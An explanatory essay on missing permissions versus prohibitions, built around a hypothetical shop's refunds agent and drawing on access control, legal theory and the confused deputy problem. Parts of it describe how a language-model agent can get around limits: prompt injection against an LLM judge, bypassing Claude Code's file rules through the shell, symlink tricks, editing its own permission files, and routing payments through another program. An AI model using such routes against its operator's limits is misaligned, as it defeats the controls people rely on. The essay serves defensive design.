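# Unable or forbidden: missing permissions and prohibitions as security restrictions

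## What is the difference between being unable to act and being forbidden to act?

In computer security, law and management, a designer can stop a party from acting by withholding the permission the action needs, so that every attempt fails, or by leaving the party able to act and making a rule against it. A bank withholds a permission if it gives its cashiers no key to the vault, and issues a prohibition if it gives them the key but tells them not to open the vault after six o'clock. "Staff can't open the vault in the evening" could describe either bank, but the two restrictions fail under different attacks and have different drawbacks. Organisations have long made this choice for human staff, and companies now face it too when they let AI programs handle money, files and messages on their behalf.

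### The refunds agent

An online shop might answer its customers with an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as "look up an order" or "send a refund". The model writes a request with the tool's name and the details, and ordinary software executes it. The shop, as the agent's operator, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads as text along with whatever the customer has written. To reach the payment service, the refund tool presents a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets its holder use certain permissions. A permission here is a recorded right of one party to perform one operation on one resource, and the system checks that record when a request arrives. Attackers can target such agents with prompt injection,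 which means planting text in material the model reads, such as a customer's email, worded to make the model follow their instructions.

The shop wants the agent to refund at most 200 euros. The shop can write "no refund above 200 euros" into the system prompt. It can have the payment service reject any larger refund. Or it can give the agent no refund tool and leave refunds to a human employee.

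A customer with a broken espresso machine asks for a 350-euro refund, and the model decides to pay it. If the limit exists only in the prompt, the refund goes through. If the payment service checks the amount, it rejects the request and returns an error. If the agent has no refund tool, it can't send the request unless it can reach the payment service another way. Withholding the tool also blocks the 20-euro refund for a late parcel, which the shop would have let the agent make.

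When a permission is missing, an attempted action fails because the system never granted the access it needs. A prohibition is a rule against an action that the restricted party can still carry out. The check in the payment service and the absent tool are missing permissions, while the sentence in the prompt is a prohibition, however sternly the shop words it. Capital letters may make the model more likely to comply, but they will not block a request that the model sends anyway.

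Ability and rule can vary independently, which gives four cases.

| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | The agent refunds 120 euros for a damaged lamp. The rules permit it and the payment service pays. | The system prompt rules out refunds above 200 euros, but the payment service would pay 350. |
| **Unable** | The rules let the agent refund 120 euros, but its credential expired overnight and the payment service rejects the request. | The system prompt rules out refunds above 200 euros, and the payment service rejects them too. |

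Security engineers worry about an agent that is able but forbidden, because the outcome depends on what the agent does. An agent that is unable but allowed has usually been stopped by a fault. It has broken no rule, and if the shop had told it to pay refunds within a week, the expired credential would excuse the delay. *A Logic of Inability* (2026), a study of how to reason formally about what agents cannot do, cites the old principle that "ought" implies "can", so a party unable to comply with a norm has no obligation to comply. When an agent is both unable and forbidden (the bottom right cell), its record can be misleading. If the payment service would have rejected every refund above 200 euros, a year without such a refund is no evidence that the agent follows the rule.

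Both mismatches, ability without entitlement and entitlement without ability, also occur in commerce. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) models a seller who goes bankrupt before a sale. The bankruptcy revokes the seller's institutional power to sell, but the goods are still in the warehouse and the seller can still hand them over. In the opposite case, the seller has already sold the goods and formally keeps the power to sell them, but no longer has them to sell. The paper calls an arrangement formally legitimate only if an active power covers everything that each agent is immediately able to do, and a designer can test for this before any agent misbehaves. A refunds agent restricted only by a sentence in its prompt fails an analogous test from the start. Closing such a gap has drawbacks, so it may not be worth closing every one.

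### Two meanings of "policy"

People use the word "policy" both for prohibitions and for rules that software enforces, which hides the distinction. A shop's refund policy may be a paragraph in the staff handbook, which people follow or ignore. An access policy in a payment service is a set of machine-readable rules that software applies to each request. *Normative Systems*, a comparison of law with information systems, notes that policies in information systems vary widely in type and purpose but are all formal, because machines execute them. A manager who says "our policy prevents refunds above 200 euros" could mean either kind, but only the software rules can prevent a refund, so it is safer to specify which. A policy that exists only as a statement is a prohibition. A policy produces missing permissions when it is applied by an enforcement point, which is a component that every request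 must pass through and that can refuse requests.

"Permission" is similarly ambiguous. In ordinary and legal speech, a permission usually lifts a prohibition on something a person could already do, as when a sign permits guests to smoke on the terrace. In an operating system, a permission makes the user able to act. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), which compares computer systems with human institutions, describes the traditional access control list, a table of the operations each user can perform on each object, such as reading or writing a file. A user whose entry lacks "write" is unable to write to the file rather than prohibited from doing so. Designers of languages for machine-readable law have to keep the two meanings separate. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which discusses one such language, eFLINT,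 distinguishes what an actor can physically do, what the norms permit, and what the actor has the institutional power to bring about, such as creating a debt by signing a purchase agreement. An actor who lacks legal permission to sign may still have the power to do so, in which case the signature is binding.

### Regimentation and enforcement

The paper on eFLINT takes its notion of institutional power from Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, two theorists of norms in computing. In 1993, in a passage that *Normative Systems* quotes, they proposed to view law, computer systems and many other kinds of organisation as sharing the same abstract structure. In each, some norms describe what ought to happen, which may differ from what does happen. A designer who specifies only what ought to happen cannot describe the state of the system after somebody does something else.

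Later researchers applied this approach to multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs act side by side. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) models such a system *M* as a set of states connected by arrows, and each path along the arrows is a possible course of events. A norm *n* singles out a set of bad paths, Viol(*M*, *n*). The designer can either make these paths inaccessible (regimentation) or leave them open and attach a penalty (sanctioning). In the shop, one arrow runs from "customer asks for 350 euros" to "shop has paid 350 euros". The check in the payment service deletes that arrow, whereas the sentence in the prompt leaves it in place and marks it as wrong.

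Leaving a forbidden action possible can be useful. In an example from Dell'Anna and colleagues, a norm forbids cars to exceed 15 kilometres an hour on a 10-kilometre road, with a fine of 10,000 euros. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a driver who obeys the norm needs at least 40. Besides rewriting the norm, Dell'Anna and colleagues consider cutting the fine to five euros so that more drivers break the limit and the traffic clears. This would not work if every car had a limiter set to 15 kilometres an hour, because drivers would be unable to go faster.

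Writers disagree about what "enforcement" covers. Dell'Anna and colleagues count both regimentation and sanctioning as enforcement. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word broadly, distinguishing "regimented" enforcement, which prevents violations, from "regulated" enforcement, which lets them happen and may attach consequences. Others use "enforcement" only for the response to a violation. This narrower use is clearer because it separates that response from regimentation, which makes violations impossible. The established name "enforcement point" does not fit the narrower use, since refusing requests is regimentation.

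A prohibition can apply even when nothing prevents the forbidden action and no sanction follows it. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes three robots that serve six offices. A robot cannot move between two offices unless a corridor connects them. A norm also forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies, but nothing in the building prevents it. Two robots break this norm in corridors where the monitor has no cameras. The monitor detects no violation, so no sanction follows, but the norm still applies to the robots. Likewise, a refund limit in a system prompt is still a prohibition when nobody reads the logs.

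An agent that restrains itself is harder to classify. Yan and colleagues review several such designs, including NoA, in which the agent filters out every action that would violate a norm it has adopted and chooses from the rest. They class this as regimentation, and to an observer the agent does look incapable of misconduct. But if the filter let a bad action through, nothing outside the agent would stop it, and a refunds agent built this way would still hold a working credential. By the definitions above, it is under a prohibition that it follows very reliably. The same is true of a language model whose training has made it unwilling to exceed a refund limit. In both cases the restraint is inside the agent, and anyone who can change how the agent reasons, for example by prompt injection, may be able to remove it.

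### Duty and disability

Legislators face both kinds of constraint. In *Governing Governance*, a dissertation on the formal analysis of institutions, King (2016) notes that governments *should* respect the treaties they have signed but *can* enact legislation only by their own law-making procedures. A statute may be valid in domestic law even if it breaches a treaty, but a text does not become a statute unless parliament votes on it.

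The classic account of this difference is Hohfeld's *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Hohfeld complained that lawyers reduced every legal relation to "rights" and "duties", and he replaced the pair with eight basic terms. Among these, a duty is the opposite of a privilege, which is the freedom to do something, and a disability is the opposite of a power, which is the legal ability to change somebody's legal position. In his example, a landowner, X, has promised Y not to sell to Z. X has a duty to Y not to sell to Z but still has the power to do so. A stranger who tries to sell X's land has a disability, so the land does not change hands whatever papers he signs.

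Hohfeld also asked what each relation means for the other side, and his answer translates well to the shop. Put a human clerk in the agent's place. If the shop merely forbids her to refund more than 200 euros, she has a duty and the shop has a matching right, but she also has the power to pay, and the shop has what Hohfeld calls a liability: it is exposed to her use of that power. If the payment service will not accept larger refunds from her, she has a disability and the shop has an immunity. A right gives the shop grounds for complaint after the money has gone. With an immunity, the money stays in the account. (Security engineers use "privilege" differently. When they say that a party should have the least privilege its task requires, they mean something closer to Hohfeld's powers.)

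Weddings show the difference clearly, because a marriage exists only if the law recognises it. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, defines a legal power as the ability to perform acts that change the legal status of oneself or others, and lists marriage among its examples. Suppose a registrar has the legal power to marry couples on any day, but her superior has forbidden her to hold weddings on Sundays. If she holds one anyway, she has disobeyed and may face discipline, but the couple are married.

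*Priest Not Authorised*, an Australian and N.Z. Cable Association report from London in October 1923, describes a case in which a priest performed a marriage ceremony without the authorisation to do so. Cicely Percival had petitioned for the restitution of conjugal rights, a court order that would have told her husband to resume married life. Father Grogan, the Roman Catholic priest who performed their ceremony, had known he was not authorised and had told them to marry before a registrar as soon as they could. The court declared the marriage invalid and dismissed her suit. The words "guilty of a felony" in the report's heading suggest that Grogan had also broken a prohibition, which would put him in the bottom right cell of the table.

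An invalid act is not necessarily wrong. In many legal systems, a person who writes a will without the required witnesses has broken no duty, but the will has no effect. Similarly, when the payment service rejects an agent's request, the rejection shows that the agent lacked a permission. Calling the attempt misconduct requires a separate rule against it and some knowledge of what the agent had read.

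A computer can stop an invalid act earlier than a court can. Father Grogan could go through the whole ceremony, and the couple could live as husband and wife until a judge looked into it. A payment service that checks requests first can reject an invalid one before any money moves. This is possible because, as *Anchoring Distributed Agency* argues, an operation such as writing a file is an institutional act, a manipulation of symbols that succeeds only if the system accepts it. A physical act, such as carrying goods out of a warehouse, can succeed without such acceptance.

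### Lack of permission and lack of skill

Hohfeld warned readers not to confuse legal power with the physical power needed to exercise it. Similar caution applies to agents. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks permission or because it lacks competence, and the two failures can look identical in a log.

Suppose the payment service accepts refunds above 200 euros if the request includes a supervisor's approval code. The agent can read the file where the shop keeps these codes, but the current model has never managed to decode its obscure format. The agent already has all the access it needs, and refunds stay at or below 200 euros only because the model can't use it. When the shop switches to a better model, that limit disappears, even though nobody has changed the prompt, the credential or the payment service, or decided to lift the restriction.

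*A Logic of Inability* states that people can trust a containment mechanism precisely because the contained system is unable to circumvent it. If the system's abilities grow, it also matters whether the inability comes from a missing permission or from a lack of skill. One way to tell is to imagine the most skilful possible expert in the agent's place, with the same tools and credentials. If the expert couldn't issue the large refund either, a permission is missing, but if the expert could, the shop was relying on the agent's lack of skill. Real systems often fall in between, because a check may contain a programming error that only a skilled attacker would find. To that extent, the protection a missing permission gives also depends on the attacker's skill.

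When an agent gains a new skill, the system's default determines whether the agent may use it. Criado and Such adopt the usual default for norms, under which everything is permitted unless a norm forbids it. Nobody writes a rule against an action that no agent has ever been able to perform, so an agent that learns to perform it is immediately allowed to do so. An access control list has the opposite default, so an operation missing from the list fails even if the list's author never thought of it.

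## How does a computer make an action impossible?

An operation missing from an access control list fails only because some program checks the list before acting and rejects any operation that has no entry. In the online shop, that program is part of the payment service.

### One refused request

Suppose the payment service distinguishes small refunds (up to 200 euros) from large ones, and the agent has permission only for small refunds. The model decides to refund 350 euros for the broken espresso machine.

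1. The refund tool sends the payment service the order number and the amount, along with the agent's credential. No money has moved yet.
2. The service identifies the requester. It looks up the credential and finds that the shop issued it to the refunds agent.
3. The service works out what the request would do. Since 350 is more than 200, this is a large refund from the shop's account.
4. The service searches the account's access list for the agent and finds an entry with one permission, "small refund".
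5. "Large refund" is missing, so the service returns an error. Nobody had to write a rule against large refunds.
6. The service logs the time, the credential, the operation and the refusal.

In step 2, the service must not rely on anything the agent writes about itself. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) illustrates this with an imaginary system in which programs exchange messages. If program 6389 sends 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the sender's number, which the sender cannot change. Similarly, the agent may claim in its message to be a supervisor, but the payment service identifies it by its credential. A credential is weaker proof than Lampson's number, because anyone who copies the credential can pass for the agent.

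After the refusal in step 5, the agent must also have no way to finish the job itself. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a design in which a program that tries to write to a block of memory never receives the block's real address. The memory system keeps that address next to the block's access list and uses it only after finding the user's name and write permission on the list. Similarly, only the payment service should have access to the bank connection. If the agent had the bank login, it could ignore the error and pay the customer directly.

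### The access matrix

Lampson described the general form of such permissions, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, his word for a context with its own set of powers, and each column for an object that needs protection. The cell where they meet lists the operations that the domain can perform on the object. The shop's matrix might look like this:

| | Order records | Payment account | Permission table |
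|---|---|---|---|
| **Refunds agent** | read | small refund | |
| **Supervisor** | read, write | small refund, large refund | read |
| **Shop owner** | read | | read, change |

*A*[*d*, *x*] is the set of operations in the cell for domain *d* and object *x*. A request by *d* to perform operation *a* on *x* succeeds only if *a* is in that set. The espresso refund fails because "large refund" is not in *A*[refunds agent, payment account].

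In a large system nearly every cell is empty, so designers store only the filled ones, by column or by row. A column is an access control list, which the system keeps with the object. The payment account's list has one entry for the agent and one for the supervisor. A row is a list of capabilities, which the system keeps with the party. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. The agent would hold two tickets, one for reading order records and one for making small refunds.

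Lists and tickets can record the same permissions, but they make different tasks easy. With a list, the shop can see who is able to pay refunds and can end the agent's access by deleting an entry. Tickets are quicker to check, but Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a holder may copy a ticket and pass it on, and the owner then has no easy way to find or cancel the copies. Many systems check a list once and then issue a ticket for later requests, as happens when a program opens a file. Access can then continue after the entry is deleted. If the agent gets a day-long ticket at nine and the shop deletes the agent's entry at noon, the agent can go on paying refunds all afternoon.

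Someone also has to write the program that sorts refunds into small and large. Lampson let an object's owner supply a procedure that decides on access and keeps its own records. As an exercise, he asked readers to design a grading program that gives student programs at most three tries at a correct answer. The payment service needs to keep similar records, or the agent could pay the 350 euros as two refunds of 175.

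### Anderson's three conditions

A correct matrix is useless if the program that consults it doesn't work. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what such a program needs. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel had to assume that some of them would write programs to take control of it. The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three conditions:

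- **It is always invoked.** If the shop's old warehouse software can still pay refunds without going through the payment service, the limit doesn't bind anyone who can use that software. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must be tamper-proof and verifiable too.
- **It is tamper-proof.** The agent must not be able to change the payment service's code or its permission table.
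- **It is small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise they can't know that it decides correctly in every case, or that nothing gets around it.

Anderson tested GCOS III, an operating system of the time, against these conditions and found that it met none of them. The computer's hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the checking mechanism didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Nor was it tamperproof, since several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

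Trying to break into a system can't show that it is secure. In 1972, "tiger teams" tested computers this way, and Anderson noted that every known attempt had succeeded. He argued that if a team had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown, because the result depended so much on who was on the team.

The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, still includes Anderson's conditions. Its entry on reference monitors, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a monitor that is tamper-proof, always invoked and fully testable. But none of the catalogue's standard packages for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems includes this entry, so an organisation can follow a package without meeting the conditions.

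### Three design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protection mechanisms and offer them as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three apply directly to missing permissions.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. It extends Anderson's "always invoked" requirement to times designers tend to forget, such as start-up, crash recovery and maintenance. It is also a reason to distrust shortcuts that reuse an earlier check, like the day-long ticket.

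Under fail-safe defaults, as with an access control list, any action that isn't explicitly permitted fails. Saltzer and Schroeder defend this rule by considering what happens when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose the payment service gains a new operation, "issue gift voucher", and nobody considers whether the agent should have it. If the service allows only listed operations, the agent can't issue vouchers, and someone who needs one will soon complain. A service that blocks only listed operations would let the agent issue vouchers of any value, and the shop might not notice for months.

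Least privilege means that each program and user gets only the permissions its task needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a boarding agent can print the passenger list for a flight, but a reservation agent can't, so a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. Complete mediation concerns only how well the system applies the matrix, so the designer also needs least privilege to decide what goes in it. Even a flawless payment service will pay 350 euros if somebody has carelessly given the agent permission for large refunds.

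In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Designers had therefore adopted the principle for deciding which permissions to enter in the matrix more readily than the two that make its enforcement trustworthy.

### Present-day devices

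All of Anderson's conditions apply to every device that withholds a permission, but each device has one on which it depends most heavily.

| Device | What does the checking | Condition it most depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system permissions | The operating system compares each file request with the file's permissions. | Tamper-proof: the agent must not be able to change those permissions. |
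| Network allow-list | A filter lets through only connections to listed addresses. | Always invoked: all traffic must pass the filter. |
| Sandbox | The operating system confines a program and everything it starts. | Small enough to verify: a flaw in the confining software can open a way out. |
| Tool list | The software around the model executes only the tools on the list. | Always invoked: no listed tool may give general access to the same resources. |
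| Narrow credential | The service that accepts the credential checks what it covers. | Tamper-proof: the agent must not be able to issue itself a wider one. |

Blocking an action in one of an agent's tools may leave the agent able to do the same thing with another. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, explains the controls in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A user can block Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening the folder that holds the user's login keys. If the agent can also run shell commands, it can still print the keys with `cat`, because the rule applies only to the file-reading tool. A sandbox prevents this by making the operating system restrict the shell and every program the shell starts, including `cat`. The undated slides describe Claude Code's sandbox as off by default, so a user who had written only tool rules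 might have had less protection than expected.

Even a check that runs every time can examine the wrong thing. In another example from the slides, an agent that may read files only inside the folder `/repo` asks for `/repo/exports/latest`. That name passes the check, but it is a symbolic link, a pointer to another location, in this case `/private/payroll`. The software has to follow the link first and then check the file it would open.

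The instructor's own settings reverse the fail-safe default by approving every shell command except those that match about 20 patterns for well-known disasters, such as erasing the whole disk. The slides reproduce these settings with a warning not to copy them. UT Austin describes these patterns as guardrails against accidents, since they can't block a command that nobody listed. The instructor relies instead on keeping copies of the work elsewhere and reviewing every change.

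### Restrictions that a party can remove

On Linux, a user can make a file read-only by removing the permission to write to it. An ordinary program running under that user's account then gets an error when it tries to change the file. But according to the Linux manual page *chmod(2)*, a program running under the account that owns a file can change the file's permissions, so the program can restore the missing permission and try again.

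Suppose the payment service reads the refund limit from such a file, and the agent runs under the account that owns it. The agent can clear the read-only flag, change the limit from 200 to 400 and refund the 350 euros. An edit fails while the flag is set, but the agent is still able to change the file, so the flag works as a prohibition. The flag also prevents accidents, and a program that clears it is unlikely to have changed the file by mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder recognise that features can be useful for preventing mistakes, but deny that these features provide any security.

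They also suggest a way to detect restrictions of this kind. Finding out whether a user called O'Hara could access a file requires checking whether O'Hara has permission now, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. The refunds agent lastingly lacks the permission only if the answer is "no" at every level. Linux has stronger settings that can block permission changes. According to *chmod(2)*, the change fails if the file is marked immutable or is on a read-only filesystem. The designer then has to check whether the agent can remove the mark or make the filesystem writable.

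Security engineers call a control discretionary if the user who creates an object can decide who gets access to it, and nondiscretionary if that user can't. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a department manager who lets employees share files as they like, provided that nobody outside the department gets access. A system can enforce this with two access lists, one that the employees can change and one that they can't, and allow an access only if both lists permit it. Claude Code combines its settings in a similar way. A rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it, wherever the rules appear, and an organisation's rules take precedence over the user's. But two of the files that hold these rules are in the project folder, where the agent may be working, so a designer should check whether the agent can edit them.

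Mandatory access control is a strict form of nondiscretionary control. *AC-3 Access Enforcement*, a copy of another entry in the NIST catalogue, explains that the system applies such a policy uniformly to every party and object under its control, and that parties can't pass on their privileges. The policy also limits what parties can do with information they have legitimately read. In a military system, for example, a program that has read a secret file may be unable to write to an unclassified one, so that it can't copy the secret across. The US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, in *Orange Book Parts I and II*, require evidence of a reference monitor for systems with mandatory protection.

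According to Saltzer and Schroeder, the main purpose of nondiscretionary controls was to let organisations safely use complex programs from outside suppliers, rather than to restrain disobedient staff. A company that borrows a program must give it data to work on, but it is usually impractical for the company to inspect all the program's code. A shop that builds its refunds agent on another company's language model is in much the same position.

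A control that is mandatory for one party may be discretionary for another. The agent can't raise its own limit if only the shop owner can change the permission table, but the owner can raise it at any time, perhaps after reading a fraudulent email. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss adding a "prescript" to powers like the owner's, a step the system requires before a change takes effect, such as a one-day delay or a request for the same change from a second person.

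### A judge that someone can persuade

A fixed limit applies whether or not a customer has a good claim. The shop could therefore put a second language model at the enforcement point to judge requests for large refunds. The payment service would send the model each of these requests with the customer's emails, and pay only if the model approved.

This judge can meet two of Anderson's conditions. The payment service submits every large refund to it, and the agent has no access to its software or to the learned numbers that determine its outputs. But the judge is too big to verify. GCOS III was already too big, and a large language model contains billions of learned numbers that nobody can inspect line by line. The shop could test it on thousands of sample emails and still not know how it would respond to the next one.

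An attacker can influence this judge without bypassing it, because the judge reads what the attacker writes. A customer could put a prompt injection in an email or invent a convincing story about a ruined wedding. If the judge approves the refund, every step has worked as designed, and the log shows it as properly authorised.

A designer therefore has to ask separately whether a party can avoid the check and whether anyone can influence its result. Whether a party can avoid the check depends on where it is placed and who can alter it, which Anderson's first two conditions address. Whether anyone can influence the result depends on what input the check uses and how it produces a decision.

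An agent can also influence the outcome of a fixed check. Suppose the payment service approves large refunds whenever a field in the request reads "supervisor approved", and the agent fills in that field. The agent can't skip the check, but it can get any refund through by writing those two words. The shop can fix this by requiring the supervisor's own credential with the approval. The check on the amount doesn't have this weakness because the service pays the same amount it checks, so if the agent writes 150 instead of 350, the customer gets 150.

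If the judge is a language model, the shop can't fix the problem by correcting one field, because any sentence in an email might affect the decision. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mechanisms that stay secure even when attackers know how they work, but a model may be secure partly because attackers haven't found the words that would change its decision. Human supervisors can also be deceived, or may approve requests without reading them.

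To classify this restriction, it helps to imagine the most skilful possible expert in the agent's place. If that expert could talk the judge into a large refund, then large refunds are not strictly impossible, and the shop is relying on the agent and its customers being less persuasive. The shop can still limit the damage with fixed checks around the judge. For example, the payment service might reject every refund above 1,000 euros, whatever the judge decides, and close a request after three refusals so that nobody can keep trying new stories.

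## What can a program still bring about without the permission?

A fixed check on the amount stops the refunds agent from paying out 350 euros itself, but the agent may be able to get another program to pay. Suppose the payment service can't refund some customers in the usual way because their cards have expired. The agent lists each of these customers in a payout file, with a bank account number and an amount. Every night a finance program reads the file and makes the transfers. This program also pays the shop's suppliers, whose bills can run to thousands of euros, so it has permission to make payments of any size.

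One afternoon the agent writes a line for the espresso machine refund, and that night the finance program pays the 350 euros. The payment service checks the finance program's credential, finds the right permission and logs a correct payment. Nobody has bypassed a check, and the agent still has no permission for large refunds.

### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller 2006), a dissertation on combining separately written programs safely, explains such cases by distinguishing permission from authority. A program's permissions determine what it may do to the objects it can access directly. Its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to a password file, but he can send messages to Alice, who has that permission. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority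 to write to the file. In a similar example from an online discussion (Karp 2026), a service updates a database whenever somebody calls it, so anyone with permission to call the service has authority to make the update.

Miller and Shapiro (2003) had already drawn this distinction in *Paradigm Regained*, but not every paper on the subject uses it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use "authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished* to mean simply the ability to access a resource.

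The shop can draw its own case as a small graph, with arrows that show how one party can affect another:

1. refunds agent → payment account (small refunds only)
2. refunds agent → payout file (the agent writes to it)
3. payout file → finance program (the program reads it)
4. finance program → payment account (payments of any size)

No single arrow lets the agent make a large payment, but arrows 2, 3 and 4 form a path to one. Whether the agent can use that path depends on the finance program. If the program pays every line in the file, the agent has authority to send any amount to any bank account, far more than the shop feared when it set the limit. If the program rejects customers' lines above 200 euros, the agent can't use the path for a large refund, even though the arrows are the same.

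Miller compares several ways of working out what a party might bring about. Call the full set of effects that parties can eventually cause EA, for "eventual authority". Nobody can calculate EA in practice, because it depends on everything that every program might do. A designer can instead calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. The set TA includes every effect for which the graph has a path. The set BA is smaller, because it takes account of what some of the programs are known to do, such as rejecting large amounts. In symbols,

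EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

An effect missing from either TA or BA can't happen, though being present doesn't mean it will. An effect missing from the list of current permissions, however, can still be in EA. In the shop, "the agent causes a large payment" is missing from the list but present in TA. The designer can remove it from BA only after checking that the finance program rejects such lines. Even then, Miller's analysis covers only effects that travel by the system's official routes, so it leaves out covert channels, such as one program signalling to another by keeping the processor busy.

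What counts as a permission also depends on where the designer draws the system's boundary. For the agent, "small refund" is a permission that the payment service either has on record or doesn't. The bank doesn't distinguish small refunds from large ones and gives the payment service access to the whole account. The 200-euro limit exists only because the payment service's code rejects larger requests. Miller describes this as a general pattern, in which programs at one level create the permissions of the level above.

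Miller finds it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant the least permission or the least authority by "least privilege". The agent needs to write to the payout file to do its job, so the shop has given it no unnecessary permission. But if the finance program pays every line in the file, the agent has far more authority than its job requires.

### The confused deputy

The best-known case of this kind comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. According to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the company kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To let it write to STAT, Tymshare gave the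 compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user who had learned the file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

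Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users sometimes had good reason to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the name BILL, but somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared in the directory. The code for the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became unsafe only when Tymshare added the licence.

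Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to use its own licence for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but it couldn't specify to the operating system which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between the two. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and programs had other kinds of authority besides access to files.

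Hardy came to favour solving this with capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that make up a row of the access matrix. The compiler receives a capability for STAT when the system is set up. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. The compiler writes the statistics with the first capability and the debugging output with the second. A user who has no right to write to BILL has no capability to pass on for that file, and typing its name achieves nothing.

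Miller, Yee and Shapiro attribute the trouble at Tymshare to two features of the old design. The first is ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. The compiler asked to open a file, and the operating system granted the request because of a licence that the compiler hadn't mentioned. The second is that a resource's name was separate from the right to use it, so one party could supply the name and another the right, whereas a capability combines the two.

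Ordinary operating systems already do this in places. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first, `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In the second, the shell opens both files and passes the open connections to `cat`. On most systems `cat` still runs with all the user's access, but it needs only those two connections for this job.

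The shop could rebuild its finance program this way. The agent would hold a capability for refunds up to 200 euros and attach it to each line in the payout file. The finance program would pay customers using only the attached capability, and suppliers using only its own. The payment service would then reject a 350-euro refund, just as it would if the agent had sent the request directly.

This works only if the finance program keeps the two capabilities apart. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. They warn in particular that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works could become a confused deputy again. A finance program written that way would try the agent's capability on the 350-euro line, get an error, and then pay with its own capability.

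Miller and colleagues also answer the old complaint that an owner can't cancel copies of a capability. The shop can give the agent a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the payment service. If the agent shares this capability, the recipients can also reach the payment service only through the forwarder, so every copy stops working when the shop switches the forwarder off.

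### What can be proved about leaks

A designer may also want to know whether the agent could ever acquire the missing permission. The access matrix can change as people create files, share them and appoint new supervisors, so a cell that is empty today may contain the permission next month.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical question. Their model consists of a matrix and a fixed set of commands that change it. A command first tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a series of simple operations: entering or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a row or column. One command might allow the owner of a file to share it:

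*if* "own" is in the cell (owner, file), *then* enter "read" into the cell (friend, file).

A right leaks if some sequence of commands ends by entering it into a cell that didn't contain it. Harrison and colleagues proved that whether a given right can leak is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof, which shows that a protection system can emulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A general test for leaks would therefore also determine whether any given computation ever finishes, which is known to be impossible.

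The result rules out a universal checker, but a designer can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to a result about programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people have written grammars for real languages and proved them unambiguous. Miller complains that readers often take the 1976 paper to mean that nobody can ever decide whether a system is safe. He says it shows that designers can very easily write rules for which the question is undecidable.

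Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns the main result. They also give an example simple enough to check by hand. Alice owns a file, and the only command that can enter the right "read" requires somebody to have "read" already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it. The same reasoning applies to the shop. If the only command that enters "large refund" requires the right to change the permission table, and no command gives the agent that right, then the agent can't award itself large refunds.

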